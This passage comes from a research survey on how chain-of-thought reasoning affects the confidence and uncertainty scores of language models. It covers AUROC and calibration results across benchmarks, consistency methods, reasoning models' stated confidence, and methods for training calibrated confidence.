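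In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four options as symptoms, including a slow heartbeat, but the model then chose slow heartbeat, which is the right answer. The probability of that letter was about ten percentage points higher than without the reasoning, even though nothing in the reasoning supported the choice. In a second example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, whereas answers that followed correct reasoning had probabilities above 99%.

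This overconfidence does not necessarily worsen the ranking, since 94% is still less than 99%. The MMLU results therefore show overconfidence but do not show whether the ranking got worse.

In a pilot experiment reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to add up to one and tested how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC, which measures this separation, from 0.86 to 0.77. The entropy over the options fell by almost three quarters.

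The fall in AUROC on ARC-Challenge is less certain because the model made few errors with reasoning. The test has 1,172 questions, so the model made about 111 errors without reasoning and about 27 with it. An AUROC computed from 27 errors has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The MMLU result is more reliable because that test is much larger. The same model made about 2,700 errors on MMLU without reasoning and about 1,200 with it, and the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

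The pilot also included a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger model R1. Cheng and colleagues switched off its reasoning by inserting an empty block where the trace normally goes. The model's AUROC on MMLU was 0.72 without reasoning and 0.64 with it. When both models reasoned, the DeepSeek model had lower entropy than the ordinary Llama on all three exams in the pilot but made more mistakes.

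### Factual questions with free-form answers

Cheng and colleagues ran their main experiments on TriviaQA, PopQA (which includes many questions about obscure people and things), the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark, a set of news articles to summarise, and TruthfulQA. They tested three reasoning prompts, the simplest of which was "Think about it step by step", on four models from 2024 and early 2025 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

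The comparison covered eight uncertainty scores. Perplexity uses the token probabilities. EigenScore measures how widely the internal representations of 15 samples spread. SelfCheck-NLI uses an entailment model to look for contradictions between the answer and 20 samples, while SelfCheck-Prompt asks the language model itself whether the samples support the answer. A hidden score and an attention score use the network's internal values and need only one reply. The last two scores are stated confidence and sharpness, which behaved almost exactly like perplexity.

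The middle columns of the table give the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, first without reasoning and then with the simplest reasoning prompt. The correctness labels come from text matching for the first three benchmarks and from a model trained to judge truthfulness for TruthfulQA. The last column counts the settings in which the AUROC fell, across all four models, all three prompts and every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

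| Score | TriviaQA | PopQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Settings with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 64 of 96 |
| EigenScore | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 48 of 96 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.60 → 0.58 | 56 of 96 |
| SelfCheck-Prompt | 0.77 → 0.69 | 0.65 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.59 → 0.55 | 68 of 96 |
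| Stated confidence | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.53 | 42 of 54 |
| Hidden score | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 53 of 96 |
| Attention score | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 41 of 96 |

For this model, the two scores that rely on its own judgement fell the most, by up to 13 points. EigenScore and SelfCheck-NLI fell on TriviaQA and improved on PopQA and HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, no score was much better than guessing even without reasoning, so the scores could not fall much further.

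Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency methods were the most robust. In one example, a model was asked to name Walter Matthau's first film. A reasoning prompt led it to a wrong answer, which it attributed to "reliable sources", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. A few of the samples still gave the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so comparing samples could reveal that the answer might be wrong.

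The counts only partly support the conclusion. EigenScore got worse in half of its settings and SelfCheck-NLI in 58%, compared with 67% for perplexity. The attention score got worse least often, but it was already weak. For the DeepSeek model on TriviaQA with text-matching labels, the AUROC of SelfCheck-NLI, a consistency score, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. EigenScore and SelfCheck-NLI both compare whole sampled texts instead of extracted final answers, so they may count different reasoning that leads to the same answer as disagreement.

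Perplexity predicted correctness less well with reasoning in 41 of 48 settings when answers were labelled by text matching, but in only 23 of 48 when they were labelled by similarity of meaning. Over all scores and both kinds of label, the AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. The three reasoning prompts are also compared with the same baseline, so an unusually good or bad baseline counts three times. The evidence that reasoning harms uncertainty scores is therefore weaker for free-form factual answers than for multiple choice.

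### Maths problems and questions about images

The scores differ far more in maths, where reasoning helps most. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had several models reason step by step through the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. For Llama-3-8B, the probability of the answer's first token had an AUROC of 0.65, while consistency, the rate at which five sampled answers matched exactly, had an AUROC of 0.93. The two figures were 0.74 and 0.95 for Qwen1.5-7B, and 0.66 and 0.95 for Mistral-7B.

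The same two scores were much closer on factual questions that Llama-3-8B answered directly, at 0.82 and 0.88. This fits the idea that reasoning makes token probability a worse predictor without affecting consistency, but the questions also changed from maths to facts. Yang and colleagues used reasoning prompts for all the maths because direct prompts gave much worse answers, so their GSM8K figures can't show how either score would perform without reasoning. They did compare the probabilities themselves under both kinds of prompt, and reasoning clearly raised them.

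Consistency also predicts correctness better on some reasoning tasks than on others. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of common-sense reasoning, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B was only 0.66. With just two possible answers, mistaken traces will often agree by chance.

Welch and colleagues ran the full comparison, with reasoning on and off, on four sets of questions about images: cat and dog breed identification (Oxford-IIIT Pet), questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro) and math problems (MathVista). They used 2025 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3 families. None of the experiments described here includes a model from 2026, so these effects may differ in size in current systems.

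The next table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, for the same model prompted to reason, and for the "Thinking" version, which its developers trained to reason.

| Benchmark | Answer probability: direct | Prompted | Thinking | Consistency: direct | Prompted | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
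| MMMU-Pro | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MathVista | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On MathVista, the Thinking model answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the direct version, but its answer probability was no longer of any use for ranking answers. The PRR of consistency was more than twice as high for the Thinking model as for the direct version.

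Across four models and four benchmarks, prompting the models to reason lowered the PRR of the answer probability in all 16 cases. It raised the PRR of consistency in all 12 cases on three of the benchmarks, but lowered it in all four cases on the pet photographs. Naming a breed depends mostly on visual recognition, and reasoning in words may add variation that has little to do with whether the model recognised the animal.

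Calibration changed in the same direction. Without reasoning, the answer probability had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three scores in 13 of 16 cases, but with reasoning, consistency had the lowest in 13 of 16.

### Two ways for the AUROC to fall

There are two explanations for these losses. One is that conditioning on the trace raises the probability of the answer whether the reasoning is good or bad. The other is selection. Reasoning corrects many errors, but it may mainly correct those that were easy to detect. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect on average, even if the trace doesn't affect their scores.

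Selection is a serious concern wherever accuracy rises a lot. On ARC-Challenge, the number of Llama's errors fell by three quarters, so the two AUROC values are based on largely different sets of errors. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model answers 100 questions, each with either high or low confidence.

| | High, right | High, wrong | Low, right | Low, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
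| Direct answers | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning, selection only | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning, conditioning only | 55 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the model uses reasoning to solve 25 of the 30 problems it had got wrong with low confidence, and it now answers them with high confidence. No other answer or score changes. The 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones form 1,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The score orders 75 · 5 = 375 of these pairs correctly and ties on another 800, which count half, so the AUROC is (375 + 400) / 1,275 = 0.61. This is 0.18 lower than before, although the trace did not make the model more confident in any wrong answer.

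In the third row, reasoning corrects no answers. It moves 20 wrong answers and 5 right ones from low confidence to high. The AUROC is almost the same as in the second row, but the results are very different for a user who discards all low-confidence answers. With direct answers, that user keeps 60, and 10 are wrong. With selection only, they keep 85, and 10 are wrong. With conditioning only, they also keep 85, but 30 are wrong.

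A lower AUROC therefore doesn't by itself mean that more errors go unnoticed. PRR has the same weakness because it adjusts for how many answers are wrong but not for how easy the wrong ones are to detect.

### Designs that separate the two

The right half of the table for MMLU excludes selection by including only questions on which the answer stays the same. The errors are identical under both prompts, so the higher ECE in all seven models must come from the probabilities. This is good evidence that conditioning inflates confidence, but it doesn't show how conditioning affects ranking, because Fu and colleagues report no AUROC for these questions, only ECE and a related squared-error measure.

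A second design follows individual questions. Welch and colleagues sorted the MathVista questions into four groups, according to whether the model was right or wrong before and after it reasoned. The answer probability tended to rise in every group, including the questions that the model got wrong both times. Selection cannot explain the rise in that group, because it contains the same wrongly answered questions before and after reasoning.

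Uncertainty scores can become less predictive with reasoning even when accuracy falls or barely improves. Accuracy fell in seven of the 16 comparisons with prompted reasoning, and the PRR of the answer probability fell in all seven. The most striking case is InternVL3-9B on MathVista, where accuracy went from 63.7% to 62.6% and the PRR from 0.75 to 0.15. On TriviaQA, reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B only about two points more accurate, as judged by text matching, while the AUROC of perplexity fell by six points. These cases don't fit the simplest form of selection, in which reasoning removes easy errors and changes nothing else. They don't rule out selection completely, because a model can correct some errors and make as many new ones that are harder to detect.

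The cleanest design edits the trace and keeps the answer fixed. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the trace of Qwen3-VL-8B contained its final answer word for word. They masked every mention of the answer in the trace and had the model recompute the probability of its original final answer. The PRR of the answer probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Selection cannot explain these increases because the answers and labels stayed the same.

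On OK-VQA, then, most of the loss comes from conditioning on the reasoning, mainly on its explicit mentions of the answer. The cause is less clear in maths. The same edit on MathVista raised the PRR from 0.12 to 0.20, far short of the 0.52 for direct answers, and random masking lowered it to −0.03. Masking may remove numbers that the calculation needs, and a line of arithmetic can determine the result without stating it. But reasoning also raised accuracy on these questions from 63% to 73%, so selection may well explain part of the gap, though the experiment cannot measure how much.

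Two further observations support conditioning. Answer probability was higher when a trace mentioned the eventual answer more often, even among wrong answers only. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so the amount of text itself does not drive the probability up.

Welch and colleagues also tested an extreme case of conditioning. They had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer 200 MathVista questions over several rounds, with all its earlier traces and answers kept in the context. The answers' log-probabilities were clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero from the second round on, meaning probabilities close to one. The model was repeating its previous answer, which was still in the context, and did not become more accurate from round to round.

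Models can also show a similar commitment by keeping their answers when asked to reconsider. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked models from 2024 to think again about their answers. GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 changed their answers much less often after a structured reasoning prompt than after a direct one, while GPT-4o changed its answers about as often after either prompt.

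### Why consistency can improve

Conditioning affects consistency less, which compares answers from separate traces. In the trace experiments on images, consistency was almost unrelated to how often a trace mentioned the answer.

Selection can still affect how well consistency separates right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found that, across models and tasks, this separation was slightly weaker where accuracy was higher. They suggest that consistency becomes less useful as errors become rare. If so, the effect was too small to stop the separation from improving on MathVista as accuracy rose.

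The improvement may be due as much to how poorly consistency performed without reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 38% of the questions correctly when it did not reason, and the ECE of its consistency was 0.53. An ECE that high is possible only if the ten samples often agreed on a wrong answer. With reasoning, accuracy rose to 48% and the ECE fell to 0.34. Separate reasoning traces can go wrong in different places and reach different answers, and this disagreement lowers the consistency score.

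## Comparisons of reasoning models by stated confidence and length of thought

Comparing separate traces takes a lot of compute, and a single long trace may already contain some of the same disagreement. A model can propose an answer, generate objections to it, try another and return to the first. If it then states its confidence, the number could reflect those reversals, whereas answer-token probability tends to rise after reasoning whether or not the answer is right. Evidence that stated confidence does this is mixed. Some studies find that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, while others find that reasoning models are overconfident, and more so when they reason for longer.

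### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used the same prompt to instruct every model to reason step by step to an answer, assess its confidence in that answer, and pick one of ten confidence categories, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The chat models therefore also wrote a chain of thought, but it was usually linear. Reasoning models more often check an answer, explore alternatives and backtrack, which Yoon and colleagues call slow thinking.

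They drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two were the factual datasets TriviaQA and NonambigQA (the NQ-Open questions that have only one reading). The other four were the maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. By their count, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, AUROC and the Brier score in 33 of 36 pairings of model and dataset. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the correctness label (1 or 0).

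The table gives results for three of the pairs on the factual questions, with the ordinary model first.

| Pair | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
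| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

Accuracy changed little on TriviaQA and fell on NonambigQA, so more accurate answers cannot explain the better calibration. Calibration differed partly because the ordinary Qwen2.5 model hardly varied its confidence. It placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the confidence categories around 85% and 95%.

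The figure of 33 is slightly too high, because the full results contain a fourth exception: R1-Distill-Qwen has a slightly higher ECE on the maths part of MMLU-Pro. The results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, also match to the third decimal on all six datasets. This is probably a copying error, so the table above omits both models.

When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of a category, the reasoning models kept their advantage in ranking better than their advantage in calibration. These models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons on factual questions. On NonambigQA, however, their ECE was higher in three of the four pairs, and for GLM it rose from 0.22 to 0.31.

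### Confidence as the trace unfolds

If slow thinking improves the stated confidence, the improvement should build up gradually along the trace. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting every trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and having the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. They then fitted a straight line to each measure.

On TriviaQA, AUROC rose with each additional tenth of the reasoning trace, by about 0.008 for R1-Distill-Qwen and about 0.026 for GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep. Calibration also improved steadily, though the fall in Qwen3's ECE was not statistically significant. The ordinary models mostly showed no significant trend, and some of the significant trends were declines. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who tested mostly ordinary models and found that stated confidence usually became less predictive after a step-by-step prompt.

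In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where its reasoning trace was cut off. Its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again once he was ruled out.

Yoon and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, then had R1-Distill-Qwen answer again from the edited text. Removing the alternatives and backtracking, so that only the steps supporting the final answer remained, raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.04 to 0.16 and lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.73. Removing only hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the ECE less, to 0.11, and raised the AUROC to 0.84. Without the hedges, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%. These values were too high on average but separated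 right answers from wrong ones well.

In the last experiment, Yoon and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in ordinary models by putting three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, on other TriviaQA questions, into the prompt as examples to imitate. For GLM-4, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while accuracy rose by less than two points. All three ordinary models improved on both factual datasets. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the baseline was a two-turn prompt that ranked answers worse than the single prompt used in the main comparison. Against the single prompt, Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.72 to 0.70, but GLM-4 and EXAONE still improved, so the effect does not seem to require special training.

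### From no reasoning to a long trace

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used one of the same models, R1-Distill-Qwen (which they call DeepSeek R1-32B), but controlled how long it reasoned. They ended each trace at a fixed budget, from zero to about 3,500 tokens. If the model tried to stop sooner, they appended "Wait," to make it continue. Because long traces take a lot of compute, they used only 270 questions, from GSM8K, TriviaQA, MMLU without its answer options, SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4) and the AIME 2024 maths competition.

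Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it reached 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The next table compares stated confidence with semantic entropy, which Podolak and Verma computed from ten answers written without reasoning. Ten short answers take about as many tokens as one answer with a 200-token reasoning trace.

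| Score | Facts: accuracy | AUROC | Maths: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy, but it made stated confidence almost as good as semantic entropy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In maths, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to match semantic entropy. The maths comparison is less fair because the two scores were applied to different answers. Semantic entropy was used to rank answers written without reasoning, three quarters of which were wrong. Stated confidence was used to rank answers written after reasoning, and the errors that remained may have been harder to detect.

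Podolak and Verma propose that the model must first write out alternatives, which its stated confidence then summarises, because it has no hidden measure of certainty to report. To test this, they gave a second model, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's trace without its final answer. GPT-4o-mini listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They used the entropy of that prediction as an uncertainty score. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the score had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.85 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

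So the trace contains enough information to rank answers about as well as the model does, but it may not contain everything the model uses. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. GPT-4o-mini's prompt also included an instruction to add the correct answer to its list of candidates, so the score may partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge.

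### Overconfidence and deeper reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported much less favourable results in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four commercial reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on ARC-Challenge, parts of MMLU, StrategyQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder sets, the models typically stated a confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. Claude was the best calibrated overall.

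Mei and colleagues varied the depth of reasoning by running Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. Averaged over all the questions, more effort improved calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5, but on SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose and ECE went up. The harm was clearest on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

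When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so o3-mini became seven points more confident in its errors. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether ranking also got worse.

They also tested whether a model can correct its confidence by rereading its trace. A fresh copy of the model received the question, the trace and the answer, and had to state its confidence in the answer without changing the answer. One prompt was neutral, a second told the model to look for flaws, and a third did the same but withheld the original confidence.

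Looking for flaws lowered the ECE of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. A chemistry question from GPQA shows both effects. o3-mini gave a wrong answer with 95% confidence, stayed at 95% after the neutral prompt, and dropped to 75% and 80% after the two critical ones. Claude gave a different wrong answer with 90% confidence and rose to 95% after all three prompts. Mei and colleagues left Gemini out because it did not support the procedure well enough.

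The gains are hard to interpret without a measure of ranking, because an overconfident model can also improve its ECE by lowering every confidence score equally, without finding any flaws.

### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are calibrated well enough to trust. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be too overconfident to trust. Even R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.20 on NonambigQA and seldom stated a confidence below 55%. The size of the advantage may also depend on the models and prompts, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning and ordinary models on TriviaQA and other short questions.

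The choice between calibration and ranking explains more. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the model tested by Podolak and Verma stated about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, and 63% of its answers were right. Its average confidence was therefore

0.63 · 95% + 0.37 · 80% ≈ 89%

which is 26 points above its accuracy. ECE can never be smaller than this gap, so it was at least 0.26, while the AUROC was 0.80. Podolak and Verma describe the model's confidence as reliable because it ranks answers well. Mei and colleagues, who measured ECE, would have called the same model badly overconfident.

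Difficulty also has a large effect on ECE. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero on a dataset where it gets 90% right and 0.5 on one where it gets 40% right. The four models in Mei and colleagues' study got more than 90% right on ARC-Challenge and MMLU but less than 40% on SimpleQA, where their ECE was higher. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found the same pattern in a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. Its ECE was 0.18 on TriviaQA, where it got 73% right, and 0.66 on a version of SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. On EntityQuestions, another factual dataset, it got 27% right and had an ECE of 0.53, but its AUROC was still 0.81.

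Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, varied difficulty while keeping the type of question fixed. They had models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the actual probability from official life tables. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%. Their confidence responded to difficulty, but less than their accuracy did, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people.

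Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on this task, compared with 0.15 for six chat models. The hard-easy effect was also much weaker in the reasoning models. Some of the chat models were small or old, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the newest commercial models in any of these comparisons. All three date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

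The remaining factor is the length of the trace. Podolak and Verma started with no reasoning, and most of their improvement came within the first few hundred tokens. Yoon and colleagues also appended "Wait," but only after the model had finished its own trace, and found no clear further gain. Mei and colleagues compared low effort with high effort, so their models were also reasoning from the start. Together, the results suggest that going from no reasoning to some helps a good deal, while extending a finished trace helps little and can raise confidence in wrong answers. Hard maths is a partial exception, since gains there continued up to 3,500 tokens.

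A reasoning trace may also carry information when the model chooses its length that it lacks when the length is imposed. A long trace can reflect that the model had not yet settled on an answer, but if the model is made to continue after settling on one, the extra text may only repeat the argument for that answer.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they raised its reasoning budget. The model had to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its errors concern the experts' confidence rather than its confidence in its own answers, so they are not further evidence against long traces.

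### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Standard training for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so this training does not encourage accurate confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards* (RLCR), a method from 2025, also rewards accurate confidence by adding a Brier score to the usual reward.

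The square in the Brier score is essential. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states s, the expected penalty is

q · (1 − s)² + (1 − q) · s²

which is smallest when s = q, so accurate confidence pays best. With the plain gap in place of its square, the expected penalty would be q · (1 − s) + (1 − q) · s. That is a straight line in s, and for any q above one half its lowest point is at s = 1. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best to state 100%.

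Training must also keep rewarding correct answers. Otherwise, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*, a model could earn the full calibration reward by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Their method has the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The first should match the chance that a reasoning trace will succeed, so training compares it with the share of correct answers among several sampled traces. The second concerns a particular answer, so training compares it with whether that answer is correct. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% relative to the best single-confidence method, and the model's accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best.

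Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, train on the spread of a model's sampled answers instead of on correctness labels directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and convert each into a vector that represents its meaning. Compute an entropy that is high when the vectors are dissimilar. It plays the same role as semantic entropy but needs no sorting into groups.
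2. Convert the entropy into a probability of error with a fitted S-shaped curve (Platt scaling), using some answers with known labels.
3. Train the model by reinforcement learning to state that probability after a short reflection on its answer.

The reward in the last step is

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

where u is the stated probability of error and t the target from step 2. The plain gap is safe here because the target is already a probability and not a label of 0 or 1. Since another step produces the answers and training leaves them fixed, the model cannot improve its reward by changing them.

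Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then tested it on held-out questions from both and on GSM8K, which was not part of this training.

| Method | Factual: ECE | AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Trained on Brier score | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
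| Trained on entropy | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The two training methods rank answers about equally well, so the benefit of entropy is better calibration. Its ECE on GSM8K is only 0.03, but its AUROC of 0.67 means that the score often fails to pick out the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues tested other models of similar size on the same benchmark, and consistency over five reasoning traces reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. Entropy also misses errors that a model repeats every time, so this training teaches the model to state a low probability of error for them.

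Xi and colleagues take the target from inside the model. They start from the finding in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This was true of both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state between the end of the reasoning trace and the answer. They trained it only on TriviaQA, where its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02. On three other factual datasets, its ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. They then replaced every confidence in the model's own traces with the probe's value and trained the base version of the model on the edited traces. In one trace, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence. The correct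 answer was Glasgow, and the edit lowered the confidence to 66%. After training, the model's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.11 on the three other datasets, down from 0.54.

These results are compatible with the reader test of Podolak and Verma, because the probe uses the hidden state after the reasoning, when the trace already contains the alternatives. The probe is also better at identifying which questions the model gets right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. On the second task, its AUROC was only 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote.

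## Observation of token uncertainty inside reasoning traces

The probe that Xi and colleagues trained reads the network at one point, just after the reasoning ends. Researchers can also measure the model's uncertainty throughout the trace. The answer is usually settled before the model states it, so any uncertainty should appear earlier, where the model chose a formula or an interpretation of the question. Several studies from 2026 found a signal there, but much of it may come from the length of the trace.

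### Uncertainty profiles

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat the trace as a time series. At each token they compute three measures:

- The entropy of the next-token distribution.
- The product p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the token that the model writes. It is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.
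- The squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's parameters. It estimates how much p would change if training had left the parameters slightly different, and it stands in for epistemic uncertainty.

Entropy and the product p(1 − p), where p is a token's probability, can rank uncertainty differently. If "the" and "a" each have a probability of 0.5, the product for "the" is at its maximum of 0.25, but the entropy is only 0.69 nats. If "the" has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand other tokens share the rest evenly, the product falls to 0.13 while the entropy rises to 6.29 nats.

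At each point in a trace, Grünefeld and colleagues compute each measure twice, once for the next token and once for the model's eventual answer, as if it had to answer at that point. They reduce each of the resulting six series to five numbers: its means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how closely it follows that line (r²). These 30 numbers form the trace's uncertainty profile. A logistic regression trained on labelled traces converts the profile into a probability that the answer is right.

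The tests of the profile used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and one trace per question. The questions came from GSM8K and from ProntoQA, a set of small artificial logic problems. The table gives the AUROC of the profile and of Self-Certainty, an older score that measures how far the token distributions are from uniform.

| Model | GSM8K: profile | Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: profile | Self-Certainty |
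|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The comparison favours the profile because it learns from labelled traces of the same model on the same dataset, whereas Self-Certainty needs no training. On ProntoQA, the profile is close to chance for two of the models. Even on GSM8K, it performs well below what consistency achieved in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, though they used mostly larger models.

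Most of the measures were higher throughout wrong traces and fell less than in right ones. The main exception is the gradient measure for the eventual answer, which was lower in wrong traces. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that wrong answers were closer to the training data than right ones, even though the steps leading to them were further from it. The r² is a less dependable sign of correctness, because right traces followed a straight line more closely in Llama 3.1 but wrong traces did so in the reasoning models. The paper reports a steeper decline for right traces in its abstract and for wrong traces in its discussion, but its detailed results support the abstract.

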